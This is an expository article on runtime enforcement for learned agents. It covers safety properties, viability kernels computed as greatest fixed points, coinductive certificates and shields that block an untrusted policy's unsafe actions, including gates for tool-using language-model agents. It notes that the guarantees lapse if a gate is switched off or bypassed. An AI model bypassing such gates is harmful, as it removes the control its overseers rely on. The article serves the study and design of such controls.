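# Runtime enforcement of safety invariants for learned agents, and the limits of decidability

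## What does it mean to keep a learned agent within safe limits?

Runtime enforcement means checking a system's actions while it runs and stepping in before one of them breaks a rule. Firewalls and memory protection work this way. More recently, runtime enforcement has been applied to learned agents, which choose their actions using a policy learned in training. Such an agent may be a network that steers a drone, or a language model that can run commands and send messages. The policy is usually contained in a neural network, and nobody has written it down in a form that a person could read and check.

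An agent that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Penalising harmful actions during training makes them rarer but does not guarantee that the trained agent will never choose one. A separate component that checks each action can sometimes provide that guarantee. How much it can guarantee depends on exactly what the engineer wants to enforce, and people often use the same words for quite different tasks.

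### States, actions and a cart

A cart rolls along a straight track towards a wall. Its state consists of two whole numbers, its distance d from the wall (0 to 10) and its speed v (0 to 4). At each step the cart changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, keeping it between 0 and 4, and then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if d falls below 0. For instance, if the cart accelerates from d = 10 and v = 2, its speed rises to 3 and it moves to d = 7.

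The pair (d, v) is the cart's *state*, meaning everything about the present that bears on what can happen next. The three speed changes are its *actions*, and the passage from one state to the next is a *transition*. An action a in state (d, v) leads to the state (d′, v′), where

v′ = min(4, max(0, v + a)) and d′ = d − v′.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which adapted runtime enforcement to learning agents, defines a policy as a function from states to actions. One policy for the cart is "hold the speed until the distance to the wall is 2 or less, then brake". A neural network trained on thousands of runs is also a policy, though it has no such short description. For a language-model agent, the state includes files, messages and permissions, and the actions include operating-system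 calls and file writes.

The cart does exactly what its controller commands, but in most real systems something outside the agent's control also affects the next state. Engineers call this a *disturbance*, and it may be wind, a slippery floor or another driver's decision. With a disturbance w, the transition becomes s′ = f(s, a, w). Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies between buildings on a grid. When it chooses to go north, it either moves north or the wind pushes it north-east. An engineer can assign probabilities to the two outcomes, or can assume the worst case, in which the more harmful one always occurs. Worst-case analysis still needs a limit on the disturbance, because no controller can withstand arbitrarily strong wind. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore treats the disturbance as unknown but bounded,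 and staying within the bound is one of the conditions of the guarantee.

### Not crashed, and still able to avoid a crash

The *permitted set*, written K, contains the states that break no rule at this moment. For the cart, these are the 55 states with d ≥ 0 (eleven distances times five speeds).

From some permitted states, the cart cannot avoid going through the wall. Suppose it is at d = 2 with v = 3. Braking as hard as it can, it drops to speed 2 and arrives at d = 0, then drops to speed 1 and goes through the wall. Any other choice gets it there sooner. With the same speed at d = 3, braking takes the cart to d = 1 and then to d = 0, where it stops. Both starting states are in the permitted set, but the cart can stay in that set only if it starts at d = 3.

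The gap between the two kinds of state grows quickly with speed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving towards a wall at speed v, with maximum deceleration u. Its braking distance is v²/(2u), so doubling its speed quadruples the distance it needs to stop. A sensor that measures only the current distance to the wall doesn't account for this. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect.

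The *viability kernel* is the largest part of the permitted set from which some choice of actions can avoid a violation forever. If there are disturbances, that choice must work against all of them within the stated bound. Researchers who treat the problem as a game against the environment call the same set the winning region, and control engineers also call it the maximal controlled invariant set. For the cart, a short calculation gives every state in the kernel.

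An *invariant* is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. This definition is sufficient for a system whose policy is fixed, such as a cart that follows a set control rule. When the agent can still choose its actions, Derajić requires only that, from every state in the set, at least one available action keeps the system in the set. The viability kernel is an invariant only in this weaker sense, because a cart inside it can stay inside but can also accelerate out.

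### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a definition, still in use, that separates safety rules such as "do not hit the wall" from liveness rules. The paper represents one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a rule as the set of runs that obey it.

A *safety property* is a rule for which every violation can be seen in a finite stretch of behaviour. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, "the lift never moves with its doors open" is a safety property, because a few seconds of video can prove that the lift broke it.

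A *liveness property* requires that something must eventually happen, and no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it. "Whoever presses the button eventually gets a lift" is a liveness property, because even after an hour of waiting the lift may still arrive. Adding a deadline, as in "The lift comes within three minutes", makes it a safety property, because three minutes and one second of video can show a violation. Schneider (2000) applies this distinction to computer systems in *Enforceable Security Policies*. A maximum waiting time for a resource is a safety property, but a promise that no user waits forever is not.

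Alpern and Schneider also proved that every rule about single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Engineers need both kinds, because a cart that never moves obeys every rule against crashing but makes no deliveries.

Some safety properties depend on the past as well as the present. Schneider's example is a rule that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The usual remedy is to add whatever memory the rule needs to the state, which here is a single bit that records whether the program has read a file. The forbidden behaviour then becomes a forbidden state, and the definitions of the permitted set and the viability kernel still apply.

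### Three different tasks

Someone who asks for proof that an agent is safe may want any of three things: a verdict on a program before it runs, a proof about one policy, or a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions as the agent proposes them. Each requires different information and has different obstacles.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, define *static analysis* as accepting or rejecting an untrusted program in finite time, before it runs. Accepted programs then run unhindered, and rejected ones never run. The analysis may include a trial run in a simulator, provided that it always reaches a verdict. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), an AI assistant writes the programs, and a gatekeeper has to rule on each one from its text. This is difficult because a single procedure has to give the right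 answer for every program the assistant, or an attacker, might submit.

To prove that one fixed policy is safe, an engineer who knows the policy in advance may spend months on the proof and use an argument that works for no other policy. One such policy has the cart hold its speed until its distance d from the wall is 2 or less, then brake. Starting from d = 10 at speed 2, the cart passes 8, 6 and 4, reaches 2, brakes, and stops at d = 1. Starting from d = 10 at speed 3, it passes 7 and 4, reaches 1, brakes to speed 2, and crashes. Braking at once from that second starting state would have stopped the cart at d = 7, so the state was inside the viability kernel even though the policy crashes from it. A proof about a policy therefore has to cover the choices the policy actually makes and specify the starting states.

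**Blocking bad actions as the agent proposes them.** A *gate* sits between the agent and the world and allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. Suppose the same cart arrives at d = 4 with speed 3. Its policy proposes to hold the speed, which would put it at d = 1, still short of the wall. A gate that checked only whether the next state was a crash would allow this, and at the following step no action could prevent a crash. A gate that checks whether the next state is in the viability kernel blocks the action and brakes instead. The cart moves to d = 2 at speed 2, where its own policy also brakes, and it stops at d = 1.

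A gate of this kind is attractive for learned agents mainly because it needs a model of the cart but no understanding of the network that drives it. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) notes that nobody knows a learning system's behaviour in advance and that the behaviour is often random, so one cannot verify the learner upfront even if it happens to be safe. The survey also explains why methods from computer security need to be changed for this setting. A security monitor typically lets a program run until it is about to break a rule and then terminates it, which works because a terminated program does no further harm. But terminating the cart's controller at speed 3 leaves the cart moving at that speed, so a gate for a physical agent has to act while a safe action still exists.

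The terminology in this area is unsettled. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses "guard" for a component that examines a program before it runs, and "monitor" for one that watches the program's actions and can stop them. Below, a *monitor* only follows events and tracks whether a rule still holds, while a *gate* can intervene. Control engineers prefer the term "safety filter" for a gate. Confusing these tasks leads to mistakes, because a theorem about judging all possible programs may not apply to a gate, and a proof about a gate no longer applies once someone switches the gate off.

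### What an algorithm can settle

Whether safety can be guaranteed depends partly on what algorithms can do. A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. It is *confirmable* if some algorithm eventually returns yes exactly when yes is correct, but may run forever when the answer is no. Textbooks call the set of cases where the answer is yes recursively enumerable.

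Questions about whether a program halts show the difference between decidable and merely confirmable properties. "This program halts within 100 steps" is decidable. Hamlen and colleagues observe that a program can read at most 100 symbols of its input in 100 steps, so a checker can simulate it on every possible input of that length. "This program eventually halts on this input" is only confirmable. Running the program confirms the claim if it halts, but a program that is still running after a year may halt later or never. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can decide this question for all programs.

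No general procedure can confirm the opposite statement, "this program never halts", whenever it is true. If one existed, we could run it alongside the procedure that confirms halting, wait for whichever answered, and so decide the halting problem. A safety property is also a claim that something never happens. Watching a program run will eventually reveal any violation that occurs, but it cannot certify that an arbitrary program will always be safe.

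Undecidability applies to a whole class of questions, so individual cases can still be proved. For example, we can prove that a program that counts down from ten and stops will halt, and that one that counts up forever will not. Safety is also decidable for some classes of agents, such as cart policies that always give the same action in the same state. The cart has 55 uncrashed states, so if it survives 55 steps, it must have visited one of them twice, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. Simulating 55 steps therefore decides whether the policy ever crashes from a given start. This argument fails for a controller with unlimited memory, because it need not repeat itself.

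*The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of the halting result, rules out governing an agent by analysing the programs it writes in a general-purpose language. Amer and colleagues accept similar limits on judging outputs in advance, but find that exact enforcement is still possible for a monitor that sees every action and can stop any of them.

That last condition is hard to meet. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish between enforcement that fails because the mechanism lacks the computing power to draw the right conclusion from what it observes and enforcement that fails because it never observes the events that matter. More computing power doesn't help with an unobserved event or a wrong model. If the cart's brakes are weaker than the gate's model specifies, the cart can hit the wall even when the gate checks every action correctly against that model.

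## How is the largest enforceable safe set computed?

To stop the cart in time, the gate had to distinguish states inside the viability kernel from those outside it. Simulating runs is a poor way to compute the kernel. A simulation covers only finitely many steps, as Aubin (2011) notes in *Viability and Capturability*, and the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length when the agent has several actions available at each step.

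The standard method works with sets of states instead of runs. It starts from the permitted set K and removes every state from which every action may lead outside the set. It repeats this on the smaller set until there are no more states to remove.

### The safety operation

For any set of states X, let F(X) be the set of permitted states from which some action leads into X whatever the disturbance:

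F(X) = { s ∈ K : there is an action a such that f(s, a, w) ∈ X for every disturbance w }.

Researchers who treat safety as a game call these states the *controllable predecessors* of X. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) describes them as the states where the controller has a safe move after which every move by the environment ends in X.

F(K) contains the states from which the agent can avoid a violation for one more step. F(F(K)), written F²(K), contains the states from which it can do so for two more steps, and each further application of F adds one more step.

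The calculation is short for the cart, which has no disturbance. Braking is always its best action, because a braking cart ends the step slower and further from the wall than it would otherwise. We can therefore describe each set in the sequence by the smallest safe distance at each of the five speeds, 0 to 4. In K, all five distances are 0.

At speed 4, the cart brakes to speed 3 and moves 3 units, so it needs a distance of at least 3 to survive one step. To survive two steps, it must still have 2 units left after that move, because speed 3 required a distance of 2 in the previous round, so it needs 3 + 2 = 5. In the next round, the requirement at speed 3 has risen to 3, so speed 4 needs 3 + 3 = 6. The same calculation at every speed gives the following table.

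| Set | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 | States in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| F(K) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 49 |
| F²(K) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 46 |
| F³(K) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 45 |
| F⁴(K) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 45 |

The fourth application of F changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. The kernel consists of the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, which are 45 of the 55 permitted states. The expression v(v − 1)/2 is the cart's stopping distance, because a cart braking from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 units before it comes to rest.

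In the other ten states, the cart has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. The computation removes six of them in the first round, three in the second and one in the third. The last one removed is d = 5 at speed 4. Hard braking from there takes the cart to d = 2, then to d = 0, and then through the wall on the third step.

### Why the calculation stops at the right set

F(X) contains only states in K, because the definition admits only permitted states. F is also *monotone*, meaning that if X lies inside Y, then F(X) lies inside F(Y), because an action that leads into X also leads into Y.

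The first fact gives F(K) ⊆ K. Applying F to both sides gives F²(K) ⊆ F(K), then F³(K) ⊆ F²(K), and so on, so the sets never grow. Once two consecutive sets are equal, all later sets are the same. Each round before that removes at least one state, so the process must stop on a finite model. Alpay and Sarıoğlu (2026) prove in *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* that, for the same operation, the number of rounds that remove anything is at most the number of states. The cart has 55 permitted states and needed three rounds.

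The set at which the sequence stops satisfies X = F(X), so it is a *fixed point* of F. F may have other fixed points. For the cart, the empty set is one, because no action leads into it. The pair of states with d = 10 and speed 0 or 1 is another, because the cart can move from either state to rest at d = 10 in one step, and no other state leads into the pair. To show that the calculation finds the viability kernel, we need to know that F has a largest fixed point, that this is the kernel, and that the sequence reaches it.

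F has a largest fixed point by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (Tarski, 1955) states the theorem for *complete lattices*, orderings where every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The subsets of K form a complete lattice under inclusion, with unions as the least upper bounds and intersections as the greatest lower bounds. By the theorem, every monotone function from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, and its fixed points also form a complete lattice, so one of them is the greatest. For F, the greatest fixed point is the union of all sets X with X ⊆ F(X).

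Tarski's proof takes only a few lines. Let U be that union.

1. Every X in the union lies inside U, so F(X) ⊆ F(U) because F is monotone. Since X ⊆ F(X), it follows that X ⊆ F(U). This holds for each X, so U ⊆ F(U).
2. Applying F to both sides gives F(U) ⊆ F(F(U)). So F(U) is itself one of the sets in the union, and F(U) ⊆ U.

Together these give U = F(U). Any other fixed point X satisfies X ⊆ F(X), so it is one of the sets in the union and lies inside U.

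The greatest fixed point U is also the viability kernel, which we can call V. Each lies inside the other.

- **U lies inside V.** Since U = F(U), every state in U has an action that leads back into U whatever the disturbance. An agent that takes such an action at every step never leaves U, and U contains only permitted states. Safety can therefore be kept forever from every state in U.
- **V lies inside U.** Take a state in V and a strategy that keeps it safe forever. After the strategy's first action, every disturbance must lead to a state from which the rest of the strategy still succeeds, and that state is also in V. Hence V ⊆ F(V), which makes V one of the sets in the union.

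The strategy in the first half of the proof depends only on the current state. A policy without memory can therefore keep the system safe from any state where a strategy that uses the full history can.

Finally, every set in the sequence K, F(K), F²(K) and so on contains U. If X ⊆ F(X), then X ⊆ K, so X ⊆ F(X) ⊆ F(K), and repeating the argument shows that X lies inside every set in the sequence. This holds for X = U, so the final set contains U. The final set is also a fixed point, so it lies inside U, and the two are equal.

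Computers can run the same loop on formulas instead of lists of states. The cart's kernel, for example, is the single formula d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. *GenSys* (2021) computes kernels this way for models with infinitely many states, where the loop may never stop. *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) shows that the iteration still leads to the greatest fixed point if it continues past every finite stage. Such an iteration is well defined mathematically, but a computer cannot run it.

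### Proving "forever" with one-step checks

Tarski's formula implies that the greatest fixed point contains every set X with X ⊆ F(X). To prove that a state is safe forever, it is therefore enough to find one such set that contains the state. This rule, the *principle of coinduction*, is often more useful than calculating the fixed point itself. The set X is called a *coinductive certificate*.

Consider the cart at d = 3 with speed 3. Let X contain four states, written as (d, v), each with an action:

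- from (3, 3), brake and arrive at (1, 2);
- from (1, 2), brake and arrive at (0, 1);
- from (0, 1), brake and arrive at (0, 0);
- from (0, 0), hold the speed and stay at (0, 0).

All four states are permitted, and each has an action that leads to a state on the list, so X ⊆ F(X). These four one-step checks prove that the cart can avoid the wall forever, and we don't need to compute the kernel or examine the other 51 states.

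A certificate can also be a formula. Let X be the set of all states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. If the cart has speed v ≥ 1 and brakes, its new speed is v − 1 and its new distance is d − (v − 1). This distance is at least v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2, which is the minimum distance in X at the new speed, so the new state is also in X. At speed 0 the cart can stay where it is. This argument covers all 45 states and would work for a track of any length.

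Passing the check proves that every state in the set is safe, but failing it shows only that the set is not a certificate. For example, if we leave (0, 0) off the list above, the check fails at (0, 1), because braking leads off the list and the other actions lead through the wall. All three remaining states are still safe.

The coinductive proof is sound, although it can look circular, since the state (0, 0) is safe because its successor is safe, and its successor is (0, 0). An ordinary proof by induction would not allow this, because it needs a base case, and staying safe forever has no final step to serve as one. If an agent started in X, always took the listed action and still broke a rule, the violation would have to happen at some particular step, say the thousandth. But the checks show that the agent is in X after one step, and so after two, and so after a thousand, and X contains only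 permitted states.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, set the two proof rules side by side. For a monotone function F:

- *induction*: if F(X) ⊆ X, then the least fixed point of F lies inside X;
- *coinduction*: if X ⊆ F(X), then X lies inside the greatest fixed point of F.

Induction thus bounds a least fixed point from above, while coinduction bounds a greatest fixed point from below. The least fixed point of the safety operation F is useless here because F(∅) = ∅, so iterating from the empty set never certifies any state.

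Chatterjee and colleagues use both rules for probabilistic systems, where the certificates assign numbers to states rather than picking out a set. They want certificates because verification programs contain bugs, rounding errors and faulty third-party libraries, so a correct-looking answer may be wrong. The same reason applies to any safety calculation. With a certificate, a large, fast, unverified program can do the search, and a small checker can then test each state. It doesn't matter how X was found, because the argument relies only on the one-step checks. Chatterjee and colleagues proved their certificates sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated the checker from that proof.

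### The losing states

Least fixed points do have a use in safety problems, which is to compute the states outside the kernel. Define a second operation on sets of states:

L(Y) = the states outside K, together with the states from which, for every action, some disturbance leads into Y.

Applied to the empty set, L gives the states that already break a rule. Applying L again adds the states from which the next step may break a rule whatever the agent does, and so on. For the cart, L adds the permitted states in the order in which they dropped out of the table: six, then three, then one. A state is in L(Y) exactly when it is not in F of the complement of Y, so the least fixed point of L is everything outside the viability kernel.

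On a finite model, the computation adds each losing state to the losing set in a numbered round, and this number limits how long the agent can avoid a violation. Each losing state therefore has a finite proof that it is losing, which lists a damaging disturbance for each action until the violation occurs. *Minkowski games* (2016) studies games where two players take turns choosing positions in space. It similarly describes the winning region of the player who wants to stay in a safe set as the greatest fixed point of an operation that removes the points where the opponent can win in finitely many rounds.

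### Supervisors and viability kernels

Tarski and Bronisław Knaster proved the version of Tarski's theorem for sets in 1927, and Tarski had the general form by 1939. Control engineers applied the idea in the 1980s, in two separate lines of research.

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham studied systems that change through events, such as a machine breaking down or a message arriving. They divided these events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. They described the desired behaviour as a *language*, meaning a set of event sequences. A supervisor can enforce such a set only if no uncontrollable event leads out of it. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) reduced deciding whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest enforceable language inside the desired one. Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On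 the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, then characterised that language as the largest fixed point of a monotone operator and computed it by iterating from the desired language.

Their survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989), illustrates the method with a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze. Every doorway is one-way and admits only one of the two animals, and the supervisor can shut all the doors except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The second condition goes beyond safety and requires an extra step in the calculation. In the resulting scheme, either animal may leave while both are at home. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the cat must stay in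 its room.

The supervisor in this example allows as much movement as the rules permit. Ramadge and Wonham explain that this is possible because the union of two enforceable languages is itself enforceable, so their model always has a single largest one. For the safety operation, the union of two certificates is likewise a certificate, because each state keeps the action it already had. A gate built on the largest set never has to block an action that a gate built on a smaller one could safely allow. But Ramadge and Wonham warn that a largest set is not guaranteed to exist in some extensions of their model, such as those with communication delays.

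The second line of research, viability theory, began with quantities that vary continuously. Aubin and Frankowska (1989), in *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions*, define the viability kernel as the largest closed viability domain inside K. A viability domain is, roughly, a set in which every state has a direction of movement that stays inside the set. One of their examples resembles the cart. A consumer's use of a scarce good must stay below a ceiling, and a rising price slows consumption, but the price can rise only at a limited rate. Once consumption passes a certain threshold below the ceiling, no permitted price rise can slow it in time.

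Both groups ran into the same practical obstacle, the size of the state space. Ramadge and Wonham's iteration takes at most m × n rounds when the system's model has m states and the model of desired behaviour has n, but m grows exponentially with the number of components in the system. For continuous quantities, the computer has to lay a grid over the state space, and Aubin finds that the tables become very large beyond four or five dimensions.

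### Who chooses, and in what order

The definition of F contains the phrase "some action … every disturbance". Changing "some" or "every", or reversing their order, gives a different operation and often a very different safe set.

Replacing "some action" with "every action" gives the set of states that are safe however the agent behaves, which Aubin calls the *invariance kernel*. An engineer needs this set to run an agent with no gate and no knowledge of its policy. For the cart, the set is empty. Even from rest at d = 10, a cart that keeps accelerating moves to d = 9, 7, 4 and 0, and then crashes. The computation removes this starting state last, in the fifth round.

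If the policy is known, F depends only on the action the policy takes. Under the policy "hold the speed until d is 2 or less, then brake", the cart is safe from all 22 states at speeds 0 and 1 and from ten of the eleven at speed 2. It crashes from every state at speeds 3 and 4. This policy therefore has 32 safe states, compared with 45 for the best possible policy.

In a third arrangement, the agent proposes an action, a gate responds, and then the environment acts. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) formalizes this for language-model agents that use tools. A permitted state qualifies if, for every proposal a the agent might make there, the gate has some response u such that every disturbance leads into the target set. Responses may include accepting, rewriting, delaying or aborting the proposal. The same iteration applies, starting from K, and it stops on any finite model.

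The set of states from which this gate can guarantee safety depends on which responses it can make. If it can replace any proposal with any action, the proposals make no difference and the set is the ordinary viability kernel. If the cart's gate can only accept a proposal or replace it with "hold the speed", it can never slow the cart down when the agent always proposes to accelerate, so it can guarantee safety only from the eleven states where the cart is already at rest.

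| What happens at each step | Order of choices | Safe states out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may take any action | every action | 0 |
| A gate can accept a proposal or hold the speed | every proposal, some response | 11 |
| The cart follows the hold-then-brake policy | the policy's action | 32 |
| A gate can substitute any action | every proposal, some response | 45 |
| A controller chooses the actions itself | some action | 45 |

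The safe set also depends on whether the disturbance comes before or after the gate acts. Suppose a robot must enter one of two corridors, and a door is about to close in one of them. If the robot has to choose first, neither corridor is safe, because either door might close. If it sees the door close before it moves, it can always take the other corridor. An engineer who writes "for every disturbance, some action" when the gate has to act first will compute a set that is too large, and the gate will eventually need information it does not have. Zhong and Zhu therefore let the gate's response depend on the proposal but never on a later disturbance. When the gate cannot observe the whole state, the calculation has to use what the gate can store in memory instead, as in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026).

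The model also includes the proposals that the agent might make, which for a language model depend on the conversation so far. One simplification is to ignore the conversation and list, for each state of the files and tools, everything the agent might ever propose there. Zhong and Zhu prove that this never enlarges the computed safe set and can shrink it. Suppose an agent proposes deletions only when its task is to tidy up, and the gate has no safe response to a deletion in a certain folder. If the model records the task, the folder is safe for an agent whose task is only to read. Without that record, the gate must be able to handle a deletion whatever the task is, so the folder drops out of the safe set for both tasks. Zhong and Zhu construct a case with just two histories and two proposals in which the simplification leaves no safe states.

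## How does a shield keep an untrusted policy inside that set?

A *shield* allows an action only if every state that action could lead to next is in the viability kernel. An engineer works out the allowed actions for each state before the agent starts, so at runtime the shield only has to identify the current state and look them up.

### Building a shield for the cart

The engineer first builds an *abstraction*, a simpler model of the real system. The cart's abstraction records its distance and speed but not its cargo or destination, which don't affect whether it can stop. An abstraction is sound for safety if it includes everything the real system can do. If it also includes things the real system cannot do, the shield may be stricter than necessary. Suppose the engineer saves memory by storing distances in pairs, so that 6 and 7 count as the same distance. The calculation must then allow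 for either distance at every step. The cart now needs a distance of 8 at speed 4 instead of 6, and the kernel shrinks from 45 states to 41.

The engineer then computes the kernel V of the abstraction with the fixed-point iteration. For each state s in V, the shield stores a menu of allowed actions:

A(s) = { a : f(s, a, w) ∈ V for every disturbance w }.

No menu is empty, because V = F(V) means every state in V has an action that leads back into V. The cart's menus fit in a small table, which gives the shortest distance at which the shield allows each action.

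| Speed | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

At d = 4 with speed 3, a gate that checked only the next state would allow all three actions, but the shield allows only braking. At d = 6 with the same speed, the shield also lets the cart hold its speed, because it would arrive at d = 3 with just enough room to stop. Across the 45 states in the kernel, the shield blocks 30 of the 135 state-action pairs, while a check of the next state alone would block only eight.

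Shields apply these menus in one of two ways. A *pre-shield* passes the menu to the agent, which can choose only from it. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action and replaces the choice if it is not on the menu. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) explains that a pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but its corrections can bias what the agent learns, because the agent chose one action and saw the result of another. The engineer also has to choose the replacement, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. Braking works as a fixed replacement for the cart because it is on the menu in every state of the kernel.

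### Why the guarantee never mentions the network

Every action on a menu leads back into V, so a shielded cart that starts in V stays there. This is true for any policy, including an untrained network or a program written to crash the cart. The policy can also change while the cart is running, so the guarantee covers training as well as deployment. The engineer still has to trust the abstraction, the reading of the current state, the code that stores and applies the menus, and the wiring that prevents the agent from bypassing the shield. All of these are usually much simpler than the network.

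The idea of having a dependable controller supervise an unreliable one is older than shielding. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues trace it to the simplex architecture in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields computed from safety games in 2015. In work presented in 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied these shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards.

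### Does a shield make the agent timid?

A common objection to shields is that they make agents too cautious, because an agent that cannot try dangerous actions may never learn to work close to the safety limit, where the best results often are. Whether this happens depends on how much the shield blocks.

A shield is *maximally permissive* if it blocks an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proves that a shield built from the full kernel has this property. If an action is not on the menu, some disturbance would take the system out of the kernel, where no strategy is guaranteed to avoid a violation, so every correct shield must block that action. A maximally permissive shield therefore never interferes with a policy that is already safe. For example, when the cart starts from d = 10 at speed 2, the shield never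 overrides the hold-then-brake policy.

Maximal permissiveness is relative to the abstraction. The shield that stores distances in pairs blocks the cart from holding its speed at d = 6 and speed 3, although the real cart could do so safely. It therefore restricts the agent more than safety requires, and a finer model fixes this.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to learning in systems with random outcomes, where the probability of ever breaking a rule must be zero. The paper proves that the policies that choose only from the kernel's menus form the largest class of policies that are always safe from every state in the kernel. A policy's *return* is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The paper compares the best return that any of these policies can achieve with the best return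 that an agent can achieve when every action it proposes passes through a maximally permissive post-shield.

The best shielded policy does as well as the best safe policy. Any policy run through the shield is safe, so it cannot do better than the best safe one. The shield never alters the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy does as well with the shield as without it. Oh and colleagues also show that an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type will converge on the shielded version.

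The theorem assumes that a maximally permissive shield exists and stays the same throughout, that every training run starts inside the kernel, that the system's behaviour and rewards do not change over time, and that the rewards are bounded. It guarantees that the shield does not lower the best return available, but not that a particular algorithm will find the best policy.

The result applies only if the shield stays in place after training. At d = 4 and speed 3, a post-shield turns all three possible proposals into braking, so all three earn the same reward and training does not favor braking. The policy may well propose to accelerate, which would crash the cart if the shield were removed.

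Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. The car's observations contain more than 40 numbers, and exact methods for computing the kernel become impractical beyond six continuous dimensions. They therefore trained networks to approximate the kernel and to steer the car to safety, and used these to build two filters:

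- A value-based filter relied directly on the network's estimate of whether the car was safe.
- A rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the safety manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the simulated car reached a known safe condition, such as standing still.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. It used a learned network, but safety did not depend on the network being accurate, because each successful simulation works like the list of braking steps that certified the cart. The value-based filter allowed some violations, though fewer than either of the two unfiltered comparison methods. Agents trained with either filter eventually earned at least as much reward as the comparison agents. On the circle task, the rollout-based filter also made learning faster, probably because the reward for speed leads an unfiltered car to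 hit the wall. Both filters only approximate the ideal one in the theorem, so the experiment shows that good approximations were permissive enough for these two tasks.

### When safety is a matter of probability

A shield that guards against every possible disturbance may have no action it can allow. If a robot on a slippery floor has even a tiny chance of sliding into a pit wherever it goes, the kernel is empty. A *probabilistic shield* allows a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking a rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if its risk is at or below a threshold. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones.

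Their software library, TempestPy, computes these risks from a model and connects the resulting shield to standard Python tools for reinforcement learning, which users of its predecessor had to do themselves. In one test, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another test, the shield assumed that an opponent would always make the most harmful move, and the risk threshold was zero. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent. Both results are averages over five runs on small grids. TempestPy cannot yet handle large models because it lists every state.

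A shield can get around this limit by computing the allowed actions only for states the agent may reach next, using the time between decisions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no one can guarantee how long the computation will take, so the method suits only agents that can safely wait for an answer.

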